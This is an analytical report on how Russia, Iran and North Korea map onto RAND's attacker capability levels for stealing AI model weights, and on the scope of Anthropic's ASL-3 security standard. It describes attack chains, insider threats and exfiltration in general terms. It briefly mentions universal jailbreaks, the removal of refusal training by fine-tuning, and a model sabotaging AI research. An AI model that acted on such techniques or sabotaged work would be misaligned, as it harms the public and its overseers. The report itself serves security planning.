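# Where Russia, Iran and North Korea Fall in Attacker Tiers for AI Weight Security

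## What the attacker tiers are for

Attacker tiers group the people and organisations that might steal an AI model by strength. Developers and policy researchers use them to decide how much protection a model needs. Defences that stop a lone hacker will not stop a foreign intelligence service, and those that might are much more expensive. A typical scheme runs from amateurs to the best state agencies in the world. Russia, Iran and North Korea all run hacking operations abroad and belong somewhere in the upper part of the scheme, but it is hard to say exactly where. They differ from one another, and from China, in skill, usual targets and domestic computing power.

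### Model weights and the worth of a copy

Developers need to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Customers of a commercial model don't have access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor or stop its use.

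Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, so some safeguards remain after the weights are stolen, but they are weak protection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, users can already remove such safeguards from models whose weights are public, for instance by retraining the models on harmful examples. A thief could do the same to a stolen model, and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company.

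The thief also avoids most of the cost of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Processing a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, cost less than half a cent, so GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. Those are 2024 prices, but the imbalance remains. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model (one that matches the best in existence) and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to remarks leaked in July 2026 and reported by the AI policy newsletter Transformer in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A state that stole finished weights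 would not need those chips for training, but it would still need enough to run the model.

The cost of training a model overstates what a thief gains, however, because anyone can download a capable open-weight model for free. The thief gains only the lead that closed models have over open ones, which the *International AI Safety Report* put at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase "years of technological advantage", but that looks high given this estimate, at least for a state that would otherwise use open models. The advantage from a stolen model also shrinks as open models improve.

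Weight theft is also different from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from someone else's. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation without copying the original weights, so those accusations are not evidence that anyone has stolen a weight file.

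### How a theft proceeds

An attack vector is one technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories, and many have little to do with computers, such as bribery, extortion, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some are cheap; RAND's example is a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the connected device.

One vector is rarely enough. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers usually combine several from different categories, in sequence or in parallel. The sequence that makes up a complete intrusion is called an attack chain. A simple one might start when an engineer at the developer types a password into a fake login page. The attacker uses the password to enter the company network, takes over an account with wider permissions, and from there reaches a server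 that can read the weights and copies them out.

An attack can start outside the developer's own systems. *AI #192*, a 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that friendly testers got into the internal messaging system of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, through vulnerabilities in third-party products. Installing updates promptly does not protect against a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed.

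Insiders can shorten the attack chain. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it for gain, out of grievance or under pressure. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many attack vectors but generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Anthropic also warned investors in its IPO filing about state-sponsored hackers, job applicants with false identities and employees whom outsiders might pressure for data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026).

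The defender's position is strongest when the attacker is copying the weights out. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. At a steady 100 megabits per second, a single terabyte takes about 22 hours to send, and an attacker who slows to one megabit per second to avoid notice needs about three months. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who already controls the server that runs the model. The defender then has two advantages: the file is large, and the server's normal output, which is text, is predictable. The attacker's advantage is that a popular model answers an enormous number of requests a day, and the weights could be hidden in any of that traffic. The study excludes other routes, such as an upload through a developer's laptop or the physical theft of a machine, which a real defender also has to watch.

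A state program, meaning a government agency or a group working for one, can attempt every step of such a chain at once and can wait. But the *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and news coverage up to October 2026 has reported no theft from a frontier developer by Russia, Iran or North Korea. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, but neither was a theft by a state.

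Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no state has tried to steal model weights. Without such cases, any judgement about where Russia, Iran and North Korea belong in the tiers has to rest on what they have done to other targets.

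### Why defenders sort attackers

A developer could make its systems as secure as it can afford without sorting attackers into tiers. General security frameworks have moved roughly in that direction. The widely used one from NIST, the US standards agency, lets each organisation set its own requirements. RAND objects that organisations given this freedom reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. Letting a company decide for itself may be acceptable when it bears its own losses, but it works less well when a stolen model could harm people who had no say in what the company spends on security.

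If a developer names the attackers it can stop, outsiders can check the claim. Testers can try to disprove "we can stop a cybercrime gang" but not "we take security seriously". RAND's operational capacity levels, a five-step scale of attacking operations, serve this purpose, and several developers' policies tie more dangerous models to defences against stronger attackers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the code accompanying the EU's AI Act similarly expects providers to set security goals in light of foreseeable threats.

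Sorting attackers into tiers also saves money. Of RAND's 38 attack vectors, eight are probably out of reach for criminal gangs and insiders but feasible for leading state operations, so a developer worried only about gangs doesn't need to pay for defenses against those eight.

The price of an attack is a poor guide to the difference between tiers. A state agency keeps attack tools in stock and reuses them, so attacking one more target costs it far less than the full price. A security team could therefore underestimate the threat from states if it assumes that few attackers would spend $500,000 on a working Chrome attack to target one company. RAND makes this point about states in general. How far it holds for Iran or North Korea depends on what each has built.

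### Capability, motive and usefulness

A tier can be based on what an attacker can do, what it wants, or what it could do with the weights. People who discuss state attackers often switch between these criteria, which can put the same country in different tiers.

Attacker tiers are usually based on capability, which includes staff, money, tools, and the protection a government gives its own hackers from arrest. Capability is hardest to judge for strong attackers, who matter most here. RAND's experts agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can, and developers have to make their own estimates without the classified intelligence that governments hold.

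A state that can break into an AI developer may still prefer to spend its best people on military secrets, on dissidents abroad or on stealing money. That is a reason to expect fewer attempts, but it is a poor basis for a defence because a government can change its priorities in a week. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains takes years. A state might also steal a model to sell rather than use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who lacks the means to exploit stolen research know-how could sell it to someone better equipped, and the same reasoning applies to model weights.

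A country with few advanced chips and few AI researchers would generally gain little from stolen research know-how, but it could still use stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, while a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, and a country with little of it could not offer the model to millions of users. But helping a small team of weapons scientists or hackers takes far less hardware.

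A less capable state may gain more from a model than a more capable one, because a rich weapons program already employs experts whom the model might replace. Security writers use the word "uplift" for the increase in what an actor can do once it has a model. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns uplift to a poorer program. Under the policy update described in NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* (2025), the company would add security protections if testing showed that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is based on what such a state could do with the model and does not address whether it could break in and take the weights.

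### Three ways to treat Russia, Iran and North Korea

A security standard can handle Russia, Iran and North Korea in three ways. It can put all states in a single tier with one required level of defence. It can use separate tiers, so that, for example, a defence can be adequate against Iran without being adequate against China. Or it can exclude some or all states by stating that it does not claim to stop them. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which is aimed mainly at non-state attackers, takes this third approach.

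Suppose a developer with basic security in place has finished a new model and can pay for one large security project this year. Going by RAND's list of measures, a project to defend against criminal gangs and insiders would gather the weights in a few tightly managed places, let staff reach them only through software that makes copying hard, set up a program to detect disloyal employees and add a second, independent layer of security. Defending against leading state operations would require all of that plus isolated storage, hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave, specialised equipment on every outside connection and a ban on personal devices near the machines. Besides the expense, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research know-how at this level would change how an organisation works day to day and perhaps require government help. They think protecting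 weights would be less of a strain because they sit in fewer places.

If all states share one tier, the developer cannot claim protection against Iran until it has paid for defences against the strongest state. It either pays for them, and probably delays the model, or admits that it has no protection against states. If states are excluded instead, it buys the cheaper project, releases the model and says plainly that foreign governments are out of scope. Those defences might still stop some state operations, but the developer has not promised that they will.

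If weaker and stronger states are placed in separate tiers, a developer can choose a mid-priced security project that would stop most of what a weaker state could attempt. This option is attractive if the differences between states are large, stable and visible from outside. If they are not, the developer will have spent its money on defenses that Russia, Iran or North Korea may already be able to defeat, and will have told its customers and its government that the model was safe from them.

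## RAND's operational capacity levels

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines each level by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and by what the attacker already had in place. Each level has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes a system able to stop operations at that level.

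| Level | People | Time | Budget | Already in place | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3: likely stops them |
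| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | About 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

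OC3 includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled researchers. A researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate but can already reach sensitive systems, and RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same. State agencies first appear at OC4, which covers many of the leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence services. Besides hackers, they employ people who recruit spies and break into buildings, and their governments give them legal cover and help them intercept communications.

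The figures are rough ceilings. An operation belongs in OC4 if it is no stronger than 100 people working for a year on $10 million. A state that put 300 people and $50 million into stealing one developer's weights would exceed that ceiling and fall into OC5, though its budget would be only a twentieth of OC5's $1 billion. Yet RAND describes OC5 as the handful of operations that the world's most capable states care about most, which hardly fits a mid-sized effort by a mid-sized power. Nevo and colleagues call the levels thresholds along a continuum, and much of what Russia, Iran or North Korea could do to a high-priority target may fall in the wide range between $10 million and $1 billion.

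The same dollar budget can also support a much larger team in some countries than in others. OC4 comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would pay for little in an American security company but would employ many more people in Iran or North Korea.

### What the security levels promise

RAND's claims about protection weaken toward the top of the scale. An SL3 system can likely stop OC3 operations, and an SL4 system can likely stop most OC4 operations. RAND describes an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

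For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark listing the minimum measures it would expect to see. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. The number rises because an attacker with many zero-days can get through several layers. At SL4 the defender also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and needs security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies before. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. It expected that some of the missing technology might take five years to develop and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. Nevo and colleagues offer the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard.

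A developer worried about Russia, Iran or North Korea therefore has to decide what level of operation each could mount against it. If Iran's best effort would resemble a crime syndicate's, SL3 is enough. If it would resemble a leading agency's standard operation, the developer needs twice as many layers of security and probably has to change how its data centres work.

### Operations, not countries

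A single state can run operations at several levels. RAND puts even a highly capable hacking group at OC2 when the group attacks at random or gives a target low priority. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 operations are rare even for them.

The same country can mount operations at different capacity levels. A foreign intelligence service with a mild interest in AI might have one officer spend three weeks sending fake login pages to staff at forty technology companies, including one AI developer. That is an OC2 operation, and SL2 defences would probably stop it. If the service assigns 100 people to the developer the following year, and some of them befriend its engineers at conferences, the operation is OC4. If the government later makes obtaining the model a top priority, the service may get 1,000 people and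 several years. SL2 defences would be adequate only against the first of these operations.

Whether Russia is "OC4" or "OC5" therefore depends partly on how much it wants the weights. It is more useful to ask how large an operation a state could mount against one AI developer, and how many of that size it could run in a year.

The second number matters because a weaker state's best operation can look like a stronger state's routine one. If Iran had its most skilled people attack a single developer for a year, the developer might face much the same attack as it would from one of dozens of Chinese teams. Both attacks would be OC4, but the developer would be in much greater danger from China, because if the attacks failed, China could send another team, while Iran would have to take its best people off something else.

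Priority depends partly on motive, so the scale combines an attacker's capability with its motive. A company can still use the scale if it has a fair idea of how attractive its models are, but using it to rank countries is harder.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government national security personnel who specialised in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND lists no specialists in Russia, Iran or North Korea. This is unsurprising in a study of attack techniques, but it limits the study's use for ranking countries.

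The experts estimated how likely an operation at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors. RAND showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The published figures are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or verbal comments that RAND could not average. RAND overruled an expert only when real cases contradicted the expert's claim, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

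Each score from 1 to 5 covers a range of 20 percentage points in the chance that one operation against one target succeeds. A 1 means at most 20 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, from 30 percent for a single attempt to about 66 percent for three independent ones, for example.

The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security and, if an attack was aimed at a particular defence, that the company had that defence. A developer that has spent heavily on security should do better than the scores suggest. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a score of 5 does not mean that the attacker has an 80 percent chance of stealing the model.

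Two of RAND's rules affect how the scores apply to states. First, each score describes the actor at that level who is best at the attack in question. The OC4 column therefore shows what a very good agency can do on an ordinary operation, and a less accomplished agency at the same level might score lower. Second, the scores take into account whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. Seizing a data centre by military force scores 1 at OC4 and only 2 at OC5 because of the likely retaliation, although RAND thinks that taking the building would not be very difficult for an army. Willingness varies between governments at least as much as skill does, and a single score for all of them hides that variation.

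### What separates the upper levels

RAND's scores for many common attacks barely differ from one level to the next. Crime syndicates and the best state operations both score 5 for tricking employees into giving up passwords. The scores differ more for attacks that need a government's patience, people or legal powers, as a selection of them shows.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
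| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining leverage over the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
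| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The eight vectors that a developer worried only about criminals can ignore all score 1 at OC3 and more than 1 at OC4. A ninth vector, military takeover, becomes possible only at OC5.

Zero-days show how much an attacker's existing resources matter. RAND cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each, so a crime syndicate can afford a few. A defender can use monitoring software and a modest number of security layers against an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can defeat the monitoring as well. Fifty zero-days at an average of $200,000 each would cost $10 million, the whole OC4 budget, so an OC4 attacker with that many must be drawing on a stock its government already holds.

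Governments stockpile zero-days in different ways. China requires researchers to report newly discovered flaws to the state before telling the affected company. RAND expects this to give the Chinese government early access to most zero-days reported from China. It thinks such a law is a fairly easy route for any state with a large community of security researchers, while other states would have to covertly gain access to researchers' private discussions. North Korea has no such open research community, so the score of 4 at OC4 is probably too high for it.

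Candidate placement means training people and helping them get sensitive jobs at the target company. It is slow and expensive, but different employers look for similar qualifications, so an agency can prepare its candidates long before it chooses a target. North Korea, whose workers have taken jobs at foreign companies under false identities, may be better at this than its overall resources suggest.

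An air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet, is one of the few defences that RAND's experts thought would work about as well against OC4 as against OC3. The score is 2 for both levels and 4 for OC5. Attackers usually cross the gap on a USB stick, and RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 families of malware built to do this over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. Networks can also be connected by accident, and one expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks of this kind detect about 300 unintended connections a year.

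North Korea's uneven strengths fit RAND's scale poorly, because RAND assumes that attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. For simplicity, RAND combines money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into a single number, and Nevo and colleagues advise readers to adjust their defences where a real attacker differs from the scores. A developer defending against North Korea might therefore prepare for an OC5 attacker in hiring and an OC3 attacker in wiretapping. Developers would learn more from assessing each country on each attack vector than from assigning it a single level.

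The experts agreed least on the scores for OC4 and OC5, and those scores are least reliable outside ordinary hacking. The experts disagreed widely about physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways into networks. The scores for six attack vectors rise by two points between OC4 and OC5, and all six are in categories on which opinions varied widely. Access to zero-days at scale, one of the clearest differences between OC3 and OC4, was also among the most disputed items.

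The experts disagreed even more about defences. Some believed the SL3 benchmark would be enough to keep out any attacker, including states. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, it matters little whether Iran belongs at OC3 or OC4, because the same defences would work against it. RAND's separation of the upper levels is a reasonable summary of informed opinion, but it is too uncertain to support fine distinctions between countries.

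### Where the four countries appear

RAND never assigns a country to a level. It names countries only as examples, mostly in an appendix that uses real attacks to show that each attack vector is possible.

China appears most often, under at least nine vectors. Besides the law on zero-days, RAND mentions a Chinese group that obtained and used a flaw known to the US National Security Agency at least four years before anyone discovered it. It also lists alleged tampering with computer hardware, a break-in at the US government's personnel office using a subcontractor's password, bribes to two US Navy sailors, intimidation of exiles, and a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. RAND presents several of these as allegations.

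RAND names Russia under three vectors. It cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening their families, lists Kim Philby as a case of candidate placement, and mentions a suspicion that a Russian encryption standard contains a deliberate weakness. Philby spied for the Soviet Union, so his case is little evidence of Russia's present abilities.

Iran appears in the appendix mainly as a victim. The appendix refers several times to Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet relied on at least four zero-days and, according to press reports that RAND cites, on front companies set up to get one mechanic into the plant at Natanz. The only mention of Iran's own hackers is in the notes, in the title of a news story about an attack that wiped a Las Vegas casino's network.

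RAND does not name North Korea as an attacker. It mentions only the country's spending, alongside figures for the United States and China, to indicate the scale on which states operate.

RAND was collecting proof that each technique works, regardless of who had used it, so these mentions shouldn't be read as a ranking. The appendix describes the SolarWinds intrusion, the NotPetya attack and the theft of Democratic Party emails without naming a culprit, though the US government has blamed Russia for all three. It also names no culprit for the WannaCry ransomware or the 2014 attack on Sony, both of which the US government blames on North Korea. With those cases added, Russia and North Korea look considerably more active than the named examples suggest, but the list doesn't show how often either could repeat such attacks.

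### A budget for North Korea

Of the three countries, RAND gives a spending figure only for North Korea. It reports that the country allegedly spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. If that is a yearly sum, it would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at the ceiling of $10 million each, or 40 to 80 percent of one full OC5 operation.

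By this arithmetic, North Korea is a serious OC4 attacker but falls somewhat short of the top group. RAND credits the top nations with more than a hundred OC4 operations, and a hundred at full budget would cost $1 billion a year. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, or 370 times the budget of one OC4 operation.

An OC5 operation may still be possible, however, because its $1 billion budget covers several years. Over four years it would cost $250 million a year, about a third to two thirds of the alleged North Korean total. A government could spend that much on one target if it were willing to give up a large part of its hackers' other work, along with any money they steal for it.

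The evidence for this figure is weak. RAND cites a May 2015 BBC News story about a defector's warnings and adds the word "allegedly". The defector may have had good access, but readers cannot check the claim, which was already nine years old when RAND used it. The range also implies a total military budget of about $4 billion, which is hard to verify for such a secretive state. If either estimate is off by half, the estimated number of operations will be off by half too.

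Dividing a national budget by $10 million would overstate how many OC4 operations a country could fund, even if the budget figure were accurate. The OC4 budget covers one operation and excludes the "vast infrastructure" the attacker already has. A national budget also has to pay for that infrastructure, for training, and for the people who find new flaws. These costs can be large. The Pentagon set aside another $2.6 billion for training alone. If half of North Korea's money went to standing costs, the rest would fund 20 to 40 OC4 operations.

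Low wages and reusable tools push the estimate back up, because they might let North Korea run an operation as capable as RAND's OC4 for far less than $10 million. But some of what OC4 assumes is hard to buy in a single year. For example, to tap foreign communications, a country needs access to cables, networks or companies outside its borders, and its total spending doesn't show whether it has that access.

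If the defector was even roughly right, North Korea could afford to run OC4 operations against several AI developers at once, but it would have to sacrifice other national spending to fund a full OC5 operation. RAND gives no comparable figure for Russia or Iran, and its figure for China is a headcount. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. That would be enough for 1,750 OC4 teams of 100 people each, but it is unlikely that all of those hackers are skilled enough.

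### The same scale for research know-how

RAND kept the five attacker levels, with their 2024 definitions and budgets unchanged, in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a separate set of security levels for these insights. They asked 20 experts to rate the attacks and ended up with 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of an engineer in conversation.

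An attacker's level matters less for stealing know-how than for stealing weights. Copying terabytes of weights takes time and bandwidth, but an important research idea may fit into a few sentences. The experts thought that even an OC1 attacker could succeed with several of the vectors, such as exploiting exposed passwords or talking to former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Iran and North Korea would therefore have a better chance of stealing a training method than their levels might suggest.

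A stolen training method is harder to use than stolen weights, which work at once, because it needs someone who can train a model. For a country that can, the method may be more useful than the weights because it can improve every model the country trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. China is far better placed to exploit such progress than Iran or North Korea because it has more computing power and talent, regardless of how well any of them can hack.

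A developer may therefore want to protect its weights and its know-how at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it believes attackers are more likely to target the weights. This would be sensible for a developer worried mainly about North Korea or Iran, but a poor defence against China, which could use both.

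## Anthropic's security standard and the state attackers it leaves out

Anthropic mostly leaves state attackers out of its security standard. Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model's abilities become dangerous enough, the company should meet a stricter standard against misuse by customers, theft of the weights, or both. Anthropic lists RAND's 2024 report among the guidance it follows, but its ASL-3 Security Standard sorts state attacks by method rather than by RAND's levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) names no country as an attacker, and neither do the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so placing Russia, Iran or North Korea in the policy requires inference.

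Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July.

| Version | In force from | Treatment of state attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | ASL-3 calls for some defence against states |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | ASL-3 covers untargeted state attacks and leaves out targeted ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs |
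| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 leaves out more kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separate from recommendations to the whole industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | ASL-3 protections remain the company's minimum; stronger security against states is a recommendation |

### Which attacks ASL-3 covers

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said developers at ASL-3 should harden their systems against non-state attackers and provide "some defense against state-level attackers". Nobody could have tested that promise, because almost any measure gives some defence. Version 2.0 replaced it with a list of attackers, a weaker commitment but one that outsiders could check.

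Version 2.2 kept the list. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic has to be "highly protected" against activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, some of its own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by using a new attack chain or recruiting an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attack chains with zero-days.

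ASL-3 can cover one attack from a country and exclude another. If an Iranian group tries leaked passwords on ten thousand companies, and Anthropic happens to be one of them, ASL-3 covers the attack. If the group then spends a month trying leaked passwords on the accounts of a dozen Anthropic engineers, ASL-3 no longer applies because the group has specifically targeted the company, even though its method is no more advanced.

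The wording is somewhat ambiguous because Anthropic explains "non-targeted" as meaning "not novel attack chains", which would keep a targeted attack with familiar tools in scope. The ambiguity matters most for the weaker states. The best Chinese or Russian teams would probably use new techniques against such a valuable target, which puts them out of scope on either reading. An Iranian or North Korean operation might need only familiar techniques and persistence. It would then be in scope under Anthropic's explanation, but out of scope if "non-targeted" is read literally.

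Anthropic's own summary points towards the narrower coverage. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company first applied the standard, puts "nation-state attackers" out of scope without qualification. It also excludes groups at the level of an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled and patient hacking groups, many of which work for states. Only "undifferentiated" attacks from state-sponsored groups remain in scope. Security companies call Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups advanced persistent threats as readily as Chinese ones, so on this wording ASL-3 does not cover attacks by the main hacking groups of any of the four countries when they single out Anthropic.

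Attackers excluded from the ASL-3 standard still face its defences, including more than 100 controls that Anthropic added. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Limits on outgoing data should eventually make it very hard to copy out a large file unnoticed, even for an intruder who controls much of the network, though Anthropic described these limits as preliminary in 2025.

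Some of these controls would also hinder a state, but Anthropic claims less for others. It allows only approved programs to run on its devices, and says that this and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". A well-equipped intelligence agency would use more sophisticated malware. Anthropic said in its announcement that the controls primarily target "sophisticated non-state actors".

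### The insiders left out in 2025

The only insiders that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) excluded from ASL-3 protection were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, changed a footnote to exclude every sophisticated insider and every insider under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The company first applied ASL-3 that same month, to its Claude Opus 4 model.

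Anthropic classes insiders as basic or sophisticated mainly by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has no access, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. ASL-3 therefore covers an employee who would first have to break into those systems, but not one who could misuse a login they already have.

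Anthropic justified the change by citing the two dangers that call for ASL-3. The first is a model that helps people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, is more likely to cause it than theft. Anthropic also thinks employees add little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The second danger is a model that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry there is sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft.

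The argument about numbers is reasonable for an employee who acts alone. It is weaker for one who works for a state, because a single employee can hand the weights to a whole government, which can pass them on. Jailbreaks are also easier to fix than thefts. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

North Korean workers who apply to many companies under false identities fit these categories badly. Mass applications look like a broad, untargeted technique, which ASL-3 covers. But if Anthropic hired such a worker, the worker would presumably count as a state-compromised insider, and ASL-3 would not cover them even if they had no access to the weights.

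The best-known dispute about the footnote concerns cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. ASL-3 is supposed to protect against corporate espionage teams, so the essay concludes that Anthropic is violating its own policy. Its author considers the choice inconsistent with what Anthropic wrote, but not especially reckless.

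Anthropic staff replied in the discussion that the May 2025 change had already put this scenario out of scope. One of them, giving a personal impression, said the exclusion depended on authorised access to the weights, so ASL-3 would still cover a partner's employees who can physically reach the machines but lack that access. They added that Anthropic might still treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident. The critic answered that this reading of the rule could class tens or even hundreds of people who don't work for Anthropic as "sophisticated insiders", which a reader would not guess from the policy.

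The staff reading fits the footnote's definition, which depends on access and does not mention who employs the insider. But it makes the exclusion considerably larger. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten any of these people, and Anthropic does not hire or manage them. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections, including against insiders, but it does not claim that those protections would stop someone with authorised access or someone working for a state.

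### Why Anthropic left states out

The one reason Anthropic gives for leaving targeted state attacks out of ASL-3 is that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. Anthropic does not argue that states are too expensive to stop or unlikely to try.

When a model needs ASL-3 protection, Anthropic also checks that it remains well short of the next set of thresholds. One of the two in version 2.2 is the weapons threshold, which is the ability to substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. Under Anthropic's working definition, a model meets this threshold if it would let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approach the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

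The second threshold is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic estimates that effective training compute, a measure that combines more computing power with better methods, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth happened in one, a roughly 1,000-fold increase (35 times 35). If a model falls short of both thresholds, Anthropic assumes states would gain little from stealing it. If the company cannot show that a model falls short, it has to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

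This makes sense for biological weapons, because a model that cannot help a moderately skilled weapons team is unlikely to help a highly skilled one, so one test covers states at both ends of the range. But a state can do harm with a model in other ways, such as advanced cyberattacks. Version 2.2 lists these as a capability to investigate but sets no threshold or required standard for them, so a model could pass both tests and still be very useful to a hacking agency.

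The reason fits Russia poorly. Russia inherited knowledge from the very large Soviet biological weapons program and probably has less to gain from a model's help there. Its intelligence services would more likely want a model that finds software flaws or writes convincing messages in English, and neither test would have ruled that out.

North Korea could also use a stolen model for hacking, which is one of its government's sources of income. It might sell the weights or charge others to use them. People with basic technical training could then run the model without safeguards, which is the danger that made ASL-3 necessary. Anthropic's stated reason covers only the harm the thief could do, not what happens if the thief passes the model on.

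The exclusion is easiest to defend for Iran, at least if Iran mainly wanted help with biological weapons, because that is close to what Anthropic tests. It is harder to defend for a nuclear program, because the threshold covers nuclear weapons but its working definition is about biologists. Iran also runs hacking operations, so the gap in the cyber tests applies to it too.

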